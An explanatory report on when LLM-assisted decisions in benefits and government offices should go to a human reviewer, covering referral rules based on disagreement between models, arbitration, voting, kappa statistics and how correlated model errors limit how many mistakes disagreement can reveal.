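# Human review of LLM-assisted decisions: when a case should go to a person

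## What does it mean for a model to support a decision?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can interpret and produce language. Benefits offices, immigration departments and banks handle thousands of similar cases, most of them made up of letters, forms and scans. Some of these organizations now use an LLM to process the documents, either before a staff member looks at them or in place of one. In human-in-the-loop review, a person examines a case and can change its outcome before it takes effect. Reviewing every case this way takes a lot of staff time, so an office may send only some cases to a person, and it then needs a rule for choosing them.

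Offices often describe the model's role as decision support, meaning that its output is one input to a decision that a person makes and answers for. Whether that description is accurate depends less on the model than on what happens to its output, so it can be accurate for one case and wrong for the next in the same queue.

### What the model does with a case

A model in a case-handling pipeline classifies, matches, extracts, summarises or recommends, and may do several of these in a row. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses BART, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to classify about 25,000 scanned letters a day, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The software lists letters whose writers may be vulnerable, for instance because they mention suicide or domestic abuse, and labels the others by topic, such as "change of address".

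Matching connects a description with an entry in a fixed list. Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), has an AI tool for employers registering a business. The employer describes the business in free text, the tool finds the five closest industry codes, and the employer checks which one fits. The agency also uses AI to extract details from employment contracts when job-centre staff process an allowance for people starting work. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses an LLM to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, some of them 50 pages or longer. A recommendation goes further than any of these because the software proposes the outcome itself.

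In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on LLM-supported decisions and sorted them into 17 roles. These include the "criteria applicator", which tests a case against a structured set of criteria, and the "data processor", which prepares material for another system. The "second opinion" role is the most relevant here, because an LLM in that role can separate straightforward cases from those that need a person, but only four of the papers fall under it. More of the papers came from medicine than from any other field, so the review is a better guide to the possible roles than to what public offices actually do.

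None of these verbs settles whether the model supports a decision or makes one. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026). A hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency, and the hospital triages them accordingly. The ICO counts this triage as an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved in the sorting, even though the software only classifies patients and a doctor presumably sees each one in the end. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, makes a similar point about office work, where a system called "support" may determine what staff see and which cases they reach first.

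### Three arrangements

An office can divide the work between model and people in three ways.

1. A person decides every case, with the model's help.
2. A person decides only the cases that the system refers, and the automated output stands for the rest.
3. A person decides no individual case, but monitors totals and can intervene.

The asylum tool belongs to the arrangement in which a person decides everything. In *Asylum*, an answer to a question in Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence specific to the claimant. That duty matters because a decision-maker who read only the summary would still sign the decision, but on facts that the model had selected. Michigan's benefits department has a similar arrangement for food aid. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*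 (2026) reports that employees there use an AI tool to go through cases line by line and check payments before they go out.

A manager who monitors totals, by contrast, might watch the daily share of refusals and suspend the software if that share suddenly doubled, without ever opening a file. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has terms for both ends of this range. In its *Key terms*, a system is "human-in-the-loop" if a person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, "human-on-the-loop" if it runs autonomously while a person supervises it as a whole and intervenes when needed, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it decides without human interaction.

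That vocabulary has no term for a system in which people review only the referred cases. A referred case has a person in the loop, but the other cases may have no one, or at most a manager who sees them only as part of a total. If an office calls the whole system "human-in-the-loop", the description is accurate only for the cases it refers.

An office can keep machine learning out of the decisions that no person makes. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, makes decisions without human input only where the issue is indisputable and software can apply the legislation to known facts, and it does not use rules derived from machine learning for these decisions. It does use AI on the attachments that customers send in. According to Kela, the software identifies the type of document and prepares it for a benefit specialist. The restriction on machine learning probably means that staff must handle many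 cases that a model could have sorted correctly.

### From output to correction

A system that refers cases starts with an automated output, such as a label, a match or a yes-or-no answer. A trigger is a condition that sends the case to a person, called the reviewer. The trigger may be a disagreement between two models, a disagreement between a model and a rule-based match (a result from fixed rules, such as an exact lookup), or an "unknown" from the model. Sending the case to the reviewer is called referral. If no trigger fires, the output stands without anyone looking at the case, which is called auto-acceptance. The record, made after the reviewer decides, shows what the model produced and what the reviewer did with it. The last step is to correct both the case and the system that got it wrong.

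Someone has to build the mechanism that refers a case to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists common misconceptions about human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). One is that automated systems will refer unusual cases to people on their own. Without an explicit mechanism for deferring, even software that registers high uncertainty may proceed. As an example of good practice, the EDPS describes a welfare system that alerts an operator when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income.

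Germany's child-benefit office has had most of these parts in place since 2019, before the current wave of LLMs. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 201906007 vom 20.06.2019* (2019), an internal directive, sets out what happens when a parent reports online that a child has left school and begun a degree. Text-recognition software converts the uploaded enrolment certificate into text. An "analytical model" then checks whether the document is an enrolment certificate, whether it comes from a known German university, whether the name is the child's, whether the dates are current, and whether it certifies a special status such as a semester of leave or part-time study. Another program compares the results with the parent's answers and the data already on file, and looks for legal or technical grounds for closer examination. If it finds none, it generates a decision proposal, which shows the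 suggested changes beside the existing data. If it cannot reach a result, it generates a processing note with any findings from the checks.

Both kinds of document arrive in the same electronic inbox, and a caseworker decides on both. The caseworker can load the proposed data into the case software and then change, add to or delete them, or discard the proposal and work as before. A history for each case shows whether a proposal is open, loaded or discarded. Caseworkers who spot a misread certificate can email the project team with the case number, the document and a short explanation. The directive makes this voluntary, so the team will not hear of every error.

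In this design, a person sees every case, and the outcome of the automated check affects only the form in which it arrives. The agency could switch to reviewing only referred cases by changing one step, so that decision proposals take effect automatically and only processing notes go to staff. The software and its outputs would stay the same. By January 2026, the agency was listing its recognition of enrolment certificates as "partial automation or decision support", which could describe either design.

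### Two files in an invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office pays a housing allowance and requires every applicant to supply a current tenancy agreement. Reviewing eligibility documents like this is an ordinary task, and a US pilot involving the AI developer Anthropic may lead to tools that help benefits staff do it (Government Technology, 2026).

Each applicant's file is a folder of scans in no particular order. The office asks two models, A and B, whether the file contains a current tenancy agreement. Neither model has access to the other's answer. If both answer "yes", the file passes the check and the application moves on to the payment calculation. If both answer "no", the office's software closes the application as incomplete and sends the applicant a letter. If the answers differ, the file goes to a reviewer.

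The first applicant has supplied the agreement, but as pages 9 to 12 of a scan titled "bank statements". Models A and B both answer "no". Because the answers match, no trigger fires and the system accepts the result. That evening the software closes the application and the letter goes out, though nobody at the office has opened the file. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) centres on the point that matching answers can mean either that both models are right or that both have made the same mistake. This office has no step for telling which has happened.

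The second applicant's agreement ran out last spring, but the file also contains a letter from the landlord extending it by a year. Model A answers "yes" and model B answers "no", so the file goes to a reviewer. She reads the agreement and the letter, checks the office's rule on extensions, finds that the two documents together are enough, and enters "yes". The application then moves on. The record includes both models' answers, her own answer and her reason. She also reports the problem with extension letters, and a colleague adds a line about them to both models' instructions.

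### Supporting a decision and making one

Suppose the office assures its applicants that the model only supports the decision. This is true for the second file, because the models' answers were why the file went to the reviewer, and she then made up her own mind from the documents. It is false for the first file, because no person made a decision between the models' answers and the letter.

Aalto University's course on LLM systems, *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, gives the example of an assistant that drafts replies and can create support tickets. If the system creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, it is in effect making an operational decision on its own. If an operator has to confirm the draft first, a person still decides whether to create the ticket, even though the model's text could be identical in both cases.

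*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, says that designing or building a system does not amount to meaningful human involvement in the decisions it produces. The office would therefore struggle to argue that people decided the first file when they set the rule that two matching answers are enough. The argument has some support in the guidance's example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. That business has made the decision itself, and its software only applies the rule. Requiring a tenancy agreement is a rule of the same kind, but someone or something has to interpret the documents to determine whether a particular set of scans contains one, and in the first file only the models did. A document check is still closer to the payment card example than a prediction of who will pay their rent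 would be, and reasonable people could disagree about where the line falls.

If staff spot-check one in every fifty auto-accepted files, the office learns something about its system in general, but no person has looked at the decisions on the other forty-nine. The ICO therefore does not regard ad hoc spot checks as sufficient. A right of appeal also does not change who made the original decision. The ICO wants a person involved before the decision applies, while it can still change, but the first applicant would be appealing after the letter had arrived.

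An office can therefore say only case by case whether its models support decisions or make them. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles without referral to a person. As an office raises coverage to save staff time, its assurance to applicants that models only support decisions becomes true for fewer of them.

For referred files, the assurance still depends on what the reviewer does. The EDPS warns that a process does not stop being automated just because a human supervises it, since people tend to go along with automated output (automation bias). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the UK Parliament's human rights committee, which said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer of the second file had the documents, a rule to apply and the power to enter either answer. If her screen had shown only model A's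 "yes" and a button to approve it, the record would look much the same, but it would be hard to say what she had decided.

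## How can disagreement between models send a case to a person?

In the housing-allowance office, two models check each file without access to each other's answers, and a fixed rule sends the file to a human reviewer if the answers differ. No model takes part in the comparison, so the office can write the rule down, test it and tell an applicant exactly why a file did or did not go to a reviewer.

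A rule that sends a case to a person when models disagree depends on what counts as a matching answer. Free-text replies almost never match word for word, so designers usually make the models choose from a fixed list. If one model files a survey question under "health insurance" and another under "medical costs", they may agree on the broad topic and disagree on the subtopic. A longer list with finer categories produces more disagreements, and more work for reviewers, even if neither model has become worse.

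Running one model and referring its low-confidence cases to a person costs less than running two, but it works only if the model's confidence falls when it is wrong. The UK's Department for Transport uses LLMs to sort the public's comments on its proposals, and its analysts checked whether the probabilities behind the yes-or-no answers could flag mistakes. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that those probabilities hardly varied. They indicated near certainty for every answer the team tested, including answers that human reviewers judged wrong. Disagreement with a second model at least provides a signal that does not come from the first model's scores.

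### An idea from human raters

Researchers who code text by hand have long compared people's labels in the same way. Two coders label the same answers separately, and if their labels often differ, the categories are probably vague or the coders need more training. For example, two researchers at the Department for Transport separately coded 50 comments on a transport-policy question and agreed well enough that one of them coded the rest alone. They used the comparison to check their coding method, while a referral rule uses it on each case to decide whether a person should review it.

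A closer precedent in machine learning is query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Several models learn from the same labelled examples, and a person then labels a new example on which they disagree. This is meant to save labelling effort, since an example on which all the models agree would probably teach them little. In a benefits office, the person's answer decides somebody's claim rather than training the models, and an easy file that every model gets wrong matters as much as a hard one.

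Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose models A and B check 100 files for a current tenancy agreement, with these results:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The models agree on 90 files. But each of them answers "yes" 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if their answers had nothing to do with each other. By chance alone, both would answer "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of files and "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two raters actually fill:

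κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each model had answered "yes" on half the files and agreed with the other on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters. On one common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect", but on a stricter scale 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The Department for Transport reports raw agreement alongside kappa, partly because kappa drops when one answer dominates, as one does here.

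Kappa describes a whole batch, so it cannot show which ten files need a reviewer. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so A and B would have a kappa of 1 if they made exactly the same mistakes.

### Where 6,954 survey questions went

*Chapter 2* of an online book about LLMs in statistical work (Webb, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a system that relies on disagreement between models. The system, the Federal Survey Concept Mapper, sorts 6,954 questions from US Census Bureau surveys into 152 subtopics under five broad topics. Webb first tried a cheaper program that scores how similar two texts are. The scores were about the same for every question and label, probably because a two-word label has so little text to compare with a hundred-word question.

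Webb then gave each question and the full list of subtopics to two models from different companies. The models agreed on both topic and subtopic for 68.5% of the questions, about 4,760, and the software accepted those labels. For another 11.8%, about 820 questions, the models chose different topics and each gave a confidence of at least 0.90. The software kept both labels and made the more confident model's choice the primary one. For the remaining 19.7%, about 1,370 questions, the models disagreed and at least one had low confidence. A third, more capable model decided these after reading the two earlier answers. The automated process could not resolve about 38 questions, which went to human experts.

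The two models therefore disagreed on roughly 2,190 questions, and fewer than one in fifty of these reached a person. *Chapter 5* of Webb's book gives a higher figure for human review, about 3% of all questions, which would still be only around one disagreement in ten. The system's coverage was at least 97% on either figure. It would have been 68.5% if every disagreement had gone to an expert.

Keeping both labels seems reasonable for this task. A question about health insurance costs can belong under both economic and social topics, and forcing a single label would lose information. A wrong extra label adds some computing later. Webb checked some of the double labels by hand and found them defensible, but did not draw a formal sample or log the checks, and accepts that higher stakes would require more thorough checking.

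A benefits office could not copy the arrangement, because an application cannot be both complete and incomplete. The confidence threshold of 0.90, which decides whether a disagreement gets another look, is also hard to defend, because Webb warns in the same chapter that an LLM's reported confidence may be equally high whether it is right or wrong. There is arguably more reason to send a case to a person when two models disagree confidently than when both are hesitant.

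The three routes in the published rule also leave out cases where both models are confident and agree on the topic but differ on the subtopic. Such cases may be fairly common, since kappa was 0.839 for topics but only 0.687 for subtopics. The three shares add up to 100%, so the software must have assigned these questions to one of the routes. An office that writes such a rule for claims should list every combination of answers and check that each leads to a definite step.

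Classifying all the questions cost about $15 in fees and took two hours, though Webb notes that the human work of designing and checking the system cost far more. When running a second model on everything is too expensive, Webb suggests running it on the first model's least confident answers plus a random sample of its confident ones. The random sample can reveal errors that the first model made with high confidence.

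### When one model reads another's answer

Sending a disagreement to a third model is called arbitration. As *Chapter 5* explains, an arbitrator is a kind of LLM judge because it assesses the other models' answers instead of doing the original task independently. If it chooses model A's answer, the office does not have two independent answers against one, because A's answer may have influenced the choice.

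Webb's figures from a later stage show how much arbitration can increase agreement. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged whether researchers could combine pairs of questions from different surveys, and what barriers there were. Their separate judgments had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537 on feasibility and 0.611 on the type of barrier. Three stronger models from the same companies then reviewed every pair with access to all the earlier judgments, and agreement rose to 0.843 and 0.796 respectively. Webb takes this as evidence that the task is well defined and that independent models can reach consensus on it.

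The rise is weaker evidence for Webb's reading than it looks. All three arbitrators saw the same earlier judgments, so they could have agreed with one another just by following the majority, without examining the questions. Webb hid which company's model had made each judgment and shuffled the order, which guards against favouring a brand or whichever judgment came first, but the arbitrators could still see the judgments themselves. The arbitrators were also more capable models and might have agreed more in any case. A useful test would be to run them on the same pairs without the earlier judgments. If kappa were still near 0.84, Webb's reading would look much stronger.

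Agreement that models reach through discussion may also be unreliable. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) cites research in which groups of LLMs settled on a premature consensus within two rounds of discussion. It also cites work showing that debate can draw models with shared training data towards the same misconception.

People have this problem too. When people coded consultation comments without seeing the output of the Department for Transport's tool, agreement (kappa) between the tool and the human labels was 0.71. When social researchers started from the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with, it was 0.91. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure the tool's influence. But the department warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first value they see.

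Arbitration can still be useful. A stronger model given two candidate answers may well be right more often than either of the first two models, and an auditor can examine its written reasons. But the case remains disputed even after the stronger model resolves it. Webb recommends storing disagreements along with their resolutions. An office that keeps only the final verdict loses the record of the disagreement, which was its only independent signal.

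### Majority voting at the Department for Transport

The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) settles disagreements by voting. The tool finds the main themes in free-text consultation comments, then identifies which comments mention each one. The department developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute for data science and AI. The department runs about 55 consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses, and the tool had processed 200,000 responses by the time of the 2025 evaluation.

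Human review happens near the start. Several LLM runs each generate candidate themes from the comments, and a further step merges the duplicates. Reviewers then read a random sample of comments and can delete, reword, merge, split or add themes. The department calls the resulting list "human-validated".

The department provides a calculator for the sample size. In its worked example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of the responses. Reviewers should start with 120 responses to be 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. A quick calculation gives a similar answer. The probability that a sample of 120 misses a given theme is about 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%, so the probability of missing at least one of the 15 is roughly 3%. If the reviewers still find new themes after 120 responses, they keep reading.

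Next, several LLMs decide which of the validated themes each response mentions, and the tool assigns a theme only if a majority of them choose it. The department's paper describes no step that sends a split vote to a person. If one of three models finds the theme "accessible travel" in a comment about a bus stop, the finished data will show that theme as absent, just as if none of the models had found it. If two of them find it, the data will show it as present, with no record that the third model didn't.

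The Department for Transport has reason to accept this, since it reports themes as broad proportions and no individual's benefit or permit depends on whether one comment has the right label. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the percentages would not represent the public even if every label were correct. A theme missing from the list does more damage than a wrong label, because no vote can assign it. The department therefore spends reviewers' time on the list and makes a formal check of the labels optional. In blind tests without that review, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified.

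Voting improved the tool's performance in the department's tests, especially in ranking themes by how often they appear. Webb makes a different objection, that majority votes produce an answer without a justification. Neither point helps with the comment about the bus stop. The tool gives confidence intervals for its percentages, but it calculates them by resampling the finished labels, so they reflect chance variation in who responded, not doubt about the labels.

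The system could already use disagreement to trigger human review, because it has each model's vote before it discards them. The department lists using variation between the models to flag themes or responses that may need expert interpretation as a possible improvement. An office that decides individual claims would need this from the start, because otherwise a case with no majority would be treated as a "no" without anyone noticing.

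### Which disagreements should a person see?

An office that sends disputed cases to people has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a review. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) looked for a threshold that keeps quality high with as little human work as possible. They used 1,034 clarification panes, the multiple-choice questions that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Crowdworkers had already rated these from 1 to 5 for preference, overall quality, coverage, diversity and the order of the options.

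Four models from around 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, a Cohere Command R model and Mistral 7B) rated the same panes, and each stated its confidence as a percentage. The system took the majority rating, the average confidence, and the standard deviation of the four confidence figures, which measures how far they spread. It accepted the rating if the average was high enough and the spread small enough, and referred everything else. Tavakoli and Zamani set both thresholds on a tenth of the data, choosing the pair that needed the least human work while keeping kappa above 0.7. (They used a weighted kappa, which counts a large mismatch more heavily than a small one.)

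For preference ratings, the best thresholds were an average of at least 90 and a spread of at most 14, which cut human effort by 45%. For the other four tasks the reduction was between 24% and 30%, so people would still have rated most of the panes. Kappa against the crowdworkers' ratings was between 0.757 and 0.847, while no single model got above 0.38 on any task.

The spread compares the models' confidence, not their ratings, although the paper describes it as a measure of disagreement between models. Suppose two models rate a pane 5, another rates it 2 and the last rates it 1, all with a confidence of 95. The spread is zero, so the system accepts a 5. If all four had rated it 5 with a confidence of 80, the pane would have gone to a person. The 45% result therefore depends on confidence scores from several models, and a rule that compared their ratings could do better or worse.

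The quality figures need even more care, because no one actually reviewed the panes that the system referred. Instead, Tavakoli and Zamani inserted the crowdworkers' existing ratings, which were also the benchmark. Every referred pane therefore automatically counted as correct, and all the remaining errors must be among the ratings the system accepted by itself.

In the published results, 239 of the 1,034 final preference ratings differed from the benchmark, and the system had accepted about 465 of the 1,034 without referral. By a rough count, about half of the accepted ratings were therefore wrong, although roughly three-quarters of these missed by only one point. For coverage, the same count suggests that about seven in ten accepted ratings were wrong. Current models would surely do better on the ratings, but a good overall score in such studies can still come almost entirely from the cases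 that people handled.

Models also disagree more often on harder questions. Researchers gave three small commercial models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5-flash and Perplexity Sonar) the titles and abstracts of papers on predicting health from wearable sensors. When the models screened broadly for relevance, pairs of models agreed on 82% to 92% of the papers, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.85. When they then applied stricter criteria about methods, populations and outcomes to the same titles and abstracts, agreement fell to between 76% and 81%, and kappa to between 0.52 and 0.62.

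Accuracy against expert decisions also fell, with the F1 score dropping from 0.81–0.89 to 0.58–0.65. This score combines the share of suitable papers a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The researchers propose automating most of the screening and, at the stricter stage, referring papers the models disagree on to a person. With any one pair of models, a person would read about one paper in five.

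This design supports only part of the proposal. Agreement and accuracy were both lower on the stricter of the two tasks, which is a good reason to expect more referrals when the criteria are strict. But the result does not show that the disputed papers were the ones the models got wrong. On the stricter task, each model accepted more than 40% of the papers that the experts had rejected, so the models were probably also wrong about many of the papers they agreed on.

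Models can also disagree in different ways, and Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the way they disagree helps to choose cases for review. They took 1,000 social-media comments from a collection on hate speech that preserves each human rater's label. Five copies of one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, decided whether to keep or remove each comment. The instructions differed: one copy focused on harm, and the others on context, community norms, free expression and law. Each copy also wrote out its reasons. Software measured how similar the reasons were and combined that with the vote:

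| Vote | Written reasons | Comments | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| 3 against 2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| 3 against 2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

A rule that referred every close vote would have sent 762 of the 1,000 comments to a person, saving little human work. Human raters disagreed most about the 127 comments on which the copies split despite giving similar reasons. In one of these, the writer complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The copies' reasons mentioned much the same features of the comment, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and law voted to keep it. A policy about which value comes first would have settled that vote, though better information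 might not have.

The combined measure was moderately better than counting votes at identifying the comments that divided human raters most. Given one such comment and one other, it ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 66% for votes alone and 50% for guessing. Its advantage over the similarity of the reasons alone also appeared with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. This advantage disappeared when all five copies received the same instructions, so it depended on their different points of view.

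One row of the table does not fit the theory well. Wawer and Chudziak regard comments with matching votes and similar reasons as candidates for automation, yet human raters disagreed more about these than about comments with matching votes but different reasons. That row has only 41 comments, so this may be chance. It may also be that five copies of one model, which share the same training, can agree for the same bad reason. The written reasons are uncertain evidence because a model can produce them to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

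The study also had a different target from a benefits office. It predicted where human raters would disagree, and did not count wrong decisions or send comments to working moderators. That target makes some sense for hate speech, because disagreement among reasonable people is itself a reason to involve a person. In a benefits case, a tenancy agreement is usually either in the file or not, and the office needs its reviewers to see the files that the models got wrong.

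## How many errors does disagreement between models reveal?

If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A rule that sends disagreements to a person therefore exposes every error that only one model makes, but none that both make. These shared errors are false agreements, and the rule's value to the housing-allowance office depends mostly on how common they are.

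### The arithmetic of shared errors

Consider only the files that contain no current tenancy agreement, so that the right answer is always "no". Model 1 wrongly answers "yes" on a share p₁ of these files, and model 2 on a share p₂. False agreement, FA, is the share on which both wrongly answer "yes". Gorbett and colleagues express it as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to go wrong on the same files. Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often.

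The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. If each model gets a score of 1 on a file it gets wrong and 0 on a file it gets right, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average over all the files is FA. Subtracting p₁p₂ gives the covariance of the scores, and dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives ρ. Each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of files that model gets wrong. Substituting these values and rearranging gives the formula, which holds for any two decision-makers, including two clerks.

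The catch rate compares the shared errors with all the errors of the more accurate model:

catch rate = 1 − FA ÷ min(p₁, p₂)

Here min(p₁, p₂) is the smaller of the two error rates. The paper calls this quantity "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the share of cases that a system handles without referral.

These rates apply only to files whose true answer is "no". For the applicant whose agreement was inside a scan titled "bank statements", the true answer was "yes", and both models missed the document. Such errors follow the same formula but have their own values of p₁, p₂ and ρ. An office has to measure these values separately, because a model that rarely reports a document that is absent may still miss many that are present.

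Suppose 10,000 files lack the agreement. The weaker model wrongly finds one in 10% of them (1,000 errors) and the better model in 5% (500 errors). If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the files, or 50. Disagreement then reveals 450 of the better model's 500 errors, a catch rate of 90%. With independent errors, the catch rate equals the weaker model's accuracy, because the models disagree whenever the better one is wrong and the weaker one is right.

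If ρ is 0.3, the square root in the formula is 0.0654, so FA = 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654 = 0.0246. The models share about 246 errors, and the catch rate falls to about 51%. The weaker model is wrong on about half the files that the better model gets wrong, compared with a tenth of all files.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Errors both models make | Better model's errors exposed | Catch rate | Files referred |
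|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 181 | 319 | 64% | 1,138 |
| 0.3 | 246 | 254 | 51% | 1,008 |
| 0.5 | 377 | 123 | 25% | 746 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 500 | 0 | 0% | 500 |

The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example because the weaker model makes twice as many errors. At 0.69, the weaker model already makes every error the better model makes.

The last column shows that fewer files go to reviewers as the models' errors become more correlated, because the models disagree less. This makes the system look as if it is improving. A manager who watches only the number of referrals could not tell a better pair of models from a pair that has started to make the same mistakes.

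At ρ = 0.3, the better model got only 254 of the 1,008 referred files wrong. The weaker model alone was wrong about the other 754. The office therefore pays for about four reviews to find one of the better model's errors, and it benefits only if the reviewers then enter the right answer. Files that do contain an agreement will add more referrals.

If the two models are equally accurate, the catch rate simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is their error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When p is low, this is close to 1 − ρ, so if the correlation is 0.5, disagreement reveals only about half of each model's errors.

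### How much real models overlap

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement on five collections of claims, such as whether a city is in a given country or whether a film review is positive. They used 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from five families, ranging from GPT-J (2021) to recent Gemma 4 models. Six can reason step by step before answering, but the researchers turned that off.

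Comparing the models' plain yes-or-no answers was a poor way to find errors. On average, a pair of models both accepted 30% of the false claims, largely because the models answered "yes" too often. If two models each accept more than half of all false claims, some of their errors must overlap, however different the models are. On three of the collections, the median catch rate was 16%, 3% and 1%.

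The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its answer. Probes were more accurate than the models' answers, and the two probes in a pair jointly accepted about 9% of the false claims. But disagreement between probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors on average. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, so the improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy.

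These error rates are far too high for an office to accept, and a current model checking a file for a tenancy agreement should do much better. It is less clear that the correlation between models' errors would also fall. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller collection, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. In the larger collection they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

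Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more overlap in their errors. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. The models they name date from about 2023 and 2024, and the trend may have continued or stopped since.

If that trend has continued, better models will make fewer shared errors but catch a smaller proportion of each other's mistakes. Suppose the office replaces its two models with a pair that are each wrong on 2% of the files, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Shared errors fall from 246 to about 102, and the catch rate drops slightly to 49%.

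The multiple-choice results also suggest that disagreement can reveal more errors when a question has several possible wrong answers. On a four-option question, two models that are both wrong may still choose different answers, so their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. In the smaller collection, this happened in 40% of the cases where both were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer. An office might therefore do better to ask which page holds the tenancy agreement than to ask whether there is one, because two models that both wrongly report an agreement could well point to different pages.

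Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations are based on how far each forecast was from the outcome, so they cannot go into the formula for yes-or-no answers, but they suggest that models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests.

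### Estimating shared errors without an answer key

An office that starts using two models does not know p₁, p₂ or ρ, since estimating them requires someone to establish the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. Each model judges a statement and, separately, its opposite, such as "this file contains a current tenancy agreement" and "this file contains no current tenancy agreement". Only one can be true, so if both models accept both statements, they have certainly made a shared error. The office can establish this without opening the file.

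The share of files on which both models accept both the true and the false statement is a minimum for false agreement. In the paper's illustration, two models judge 100 pairs of such statements, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of the ten they also accept the true statement, so the check reveals six shared errors. In the other four they reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

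The check revealed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the collection, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes". It works worst for models that never contradict themselves, which are the ones an office would most like to use. To find the rest of these errors, someone has to look at a sample of the files on which the models agreed.

### Does a different company's model help?

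Many designers choose the second model from another company because they expect different training to lead to different mistakes. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family, with an average correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36 on one kind of probe and 0.35 instead of 0.42 on the other. But the rate of false agreement was about the same. Pairs from different families falsely agreed 8.9% of the time on both kinds of probe, compared with 9.8% on the first and 8.4% on the second for pairs from the same family. Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the rate on the second kind of probe was 8.4% for both types of pair.

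The paper concludes that developers should choose a pair of models by measuring its shared errors rather than by looking at model families. That seems right, since false agreement varied from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The paper also suggests that lower correlation helps little, but this depends on how inaccurate its models were. At their error rates, chance alone explains about half of the overlap, compared with only 50 of the 246 shared errors in the housing example. Reducing ρ in that example from 0.3 to 0.2, about the same improvement as in the first comparison, would remove 65 shared errors, more than a quarter of the total. Lower correlation therefore matters more as models become more accurate.

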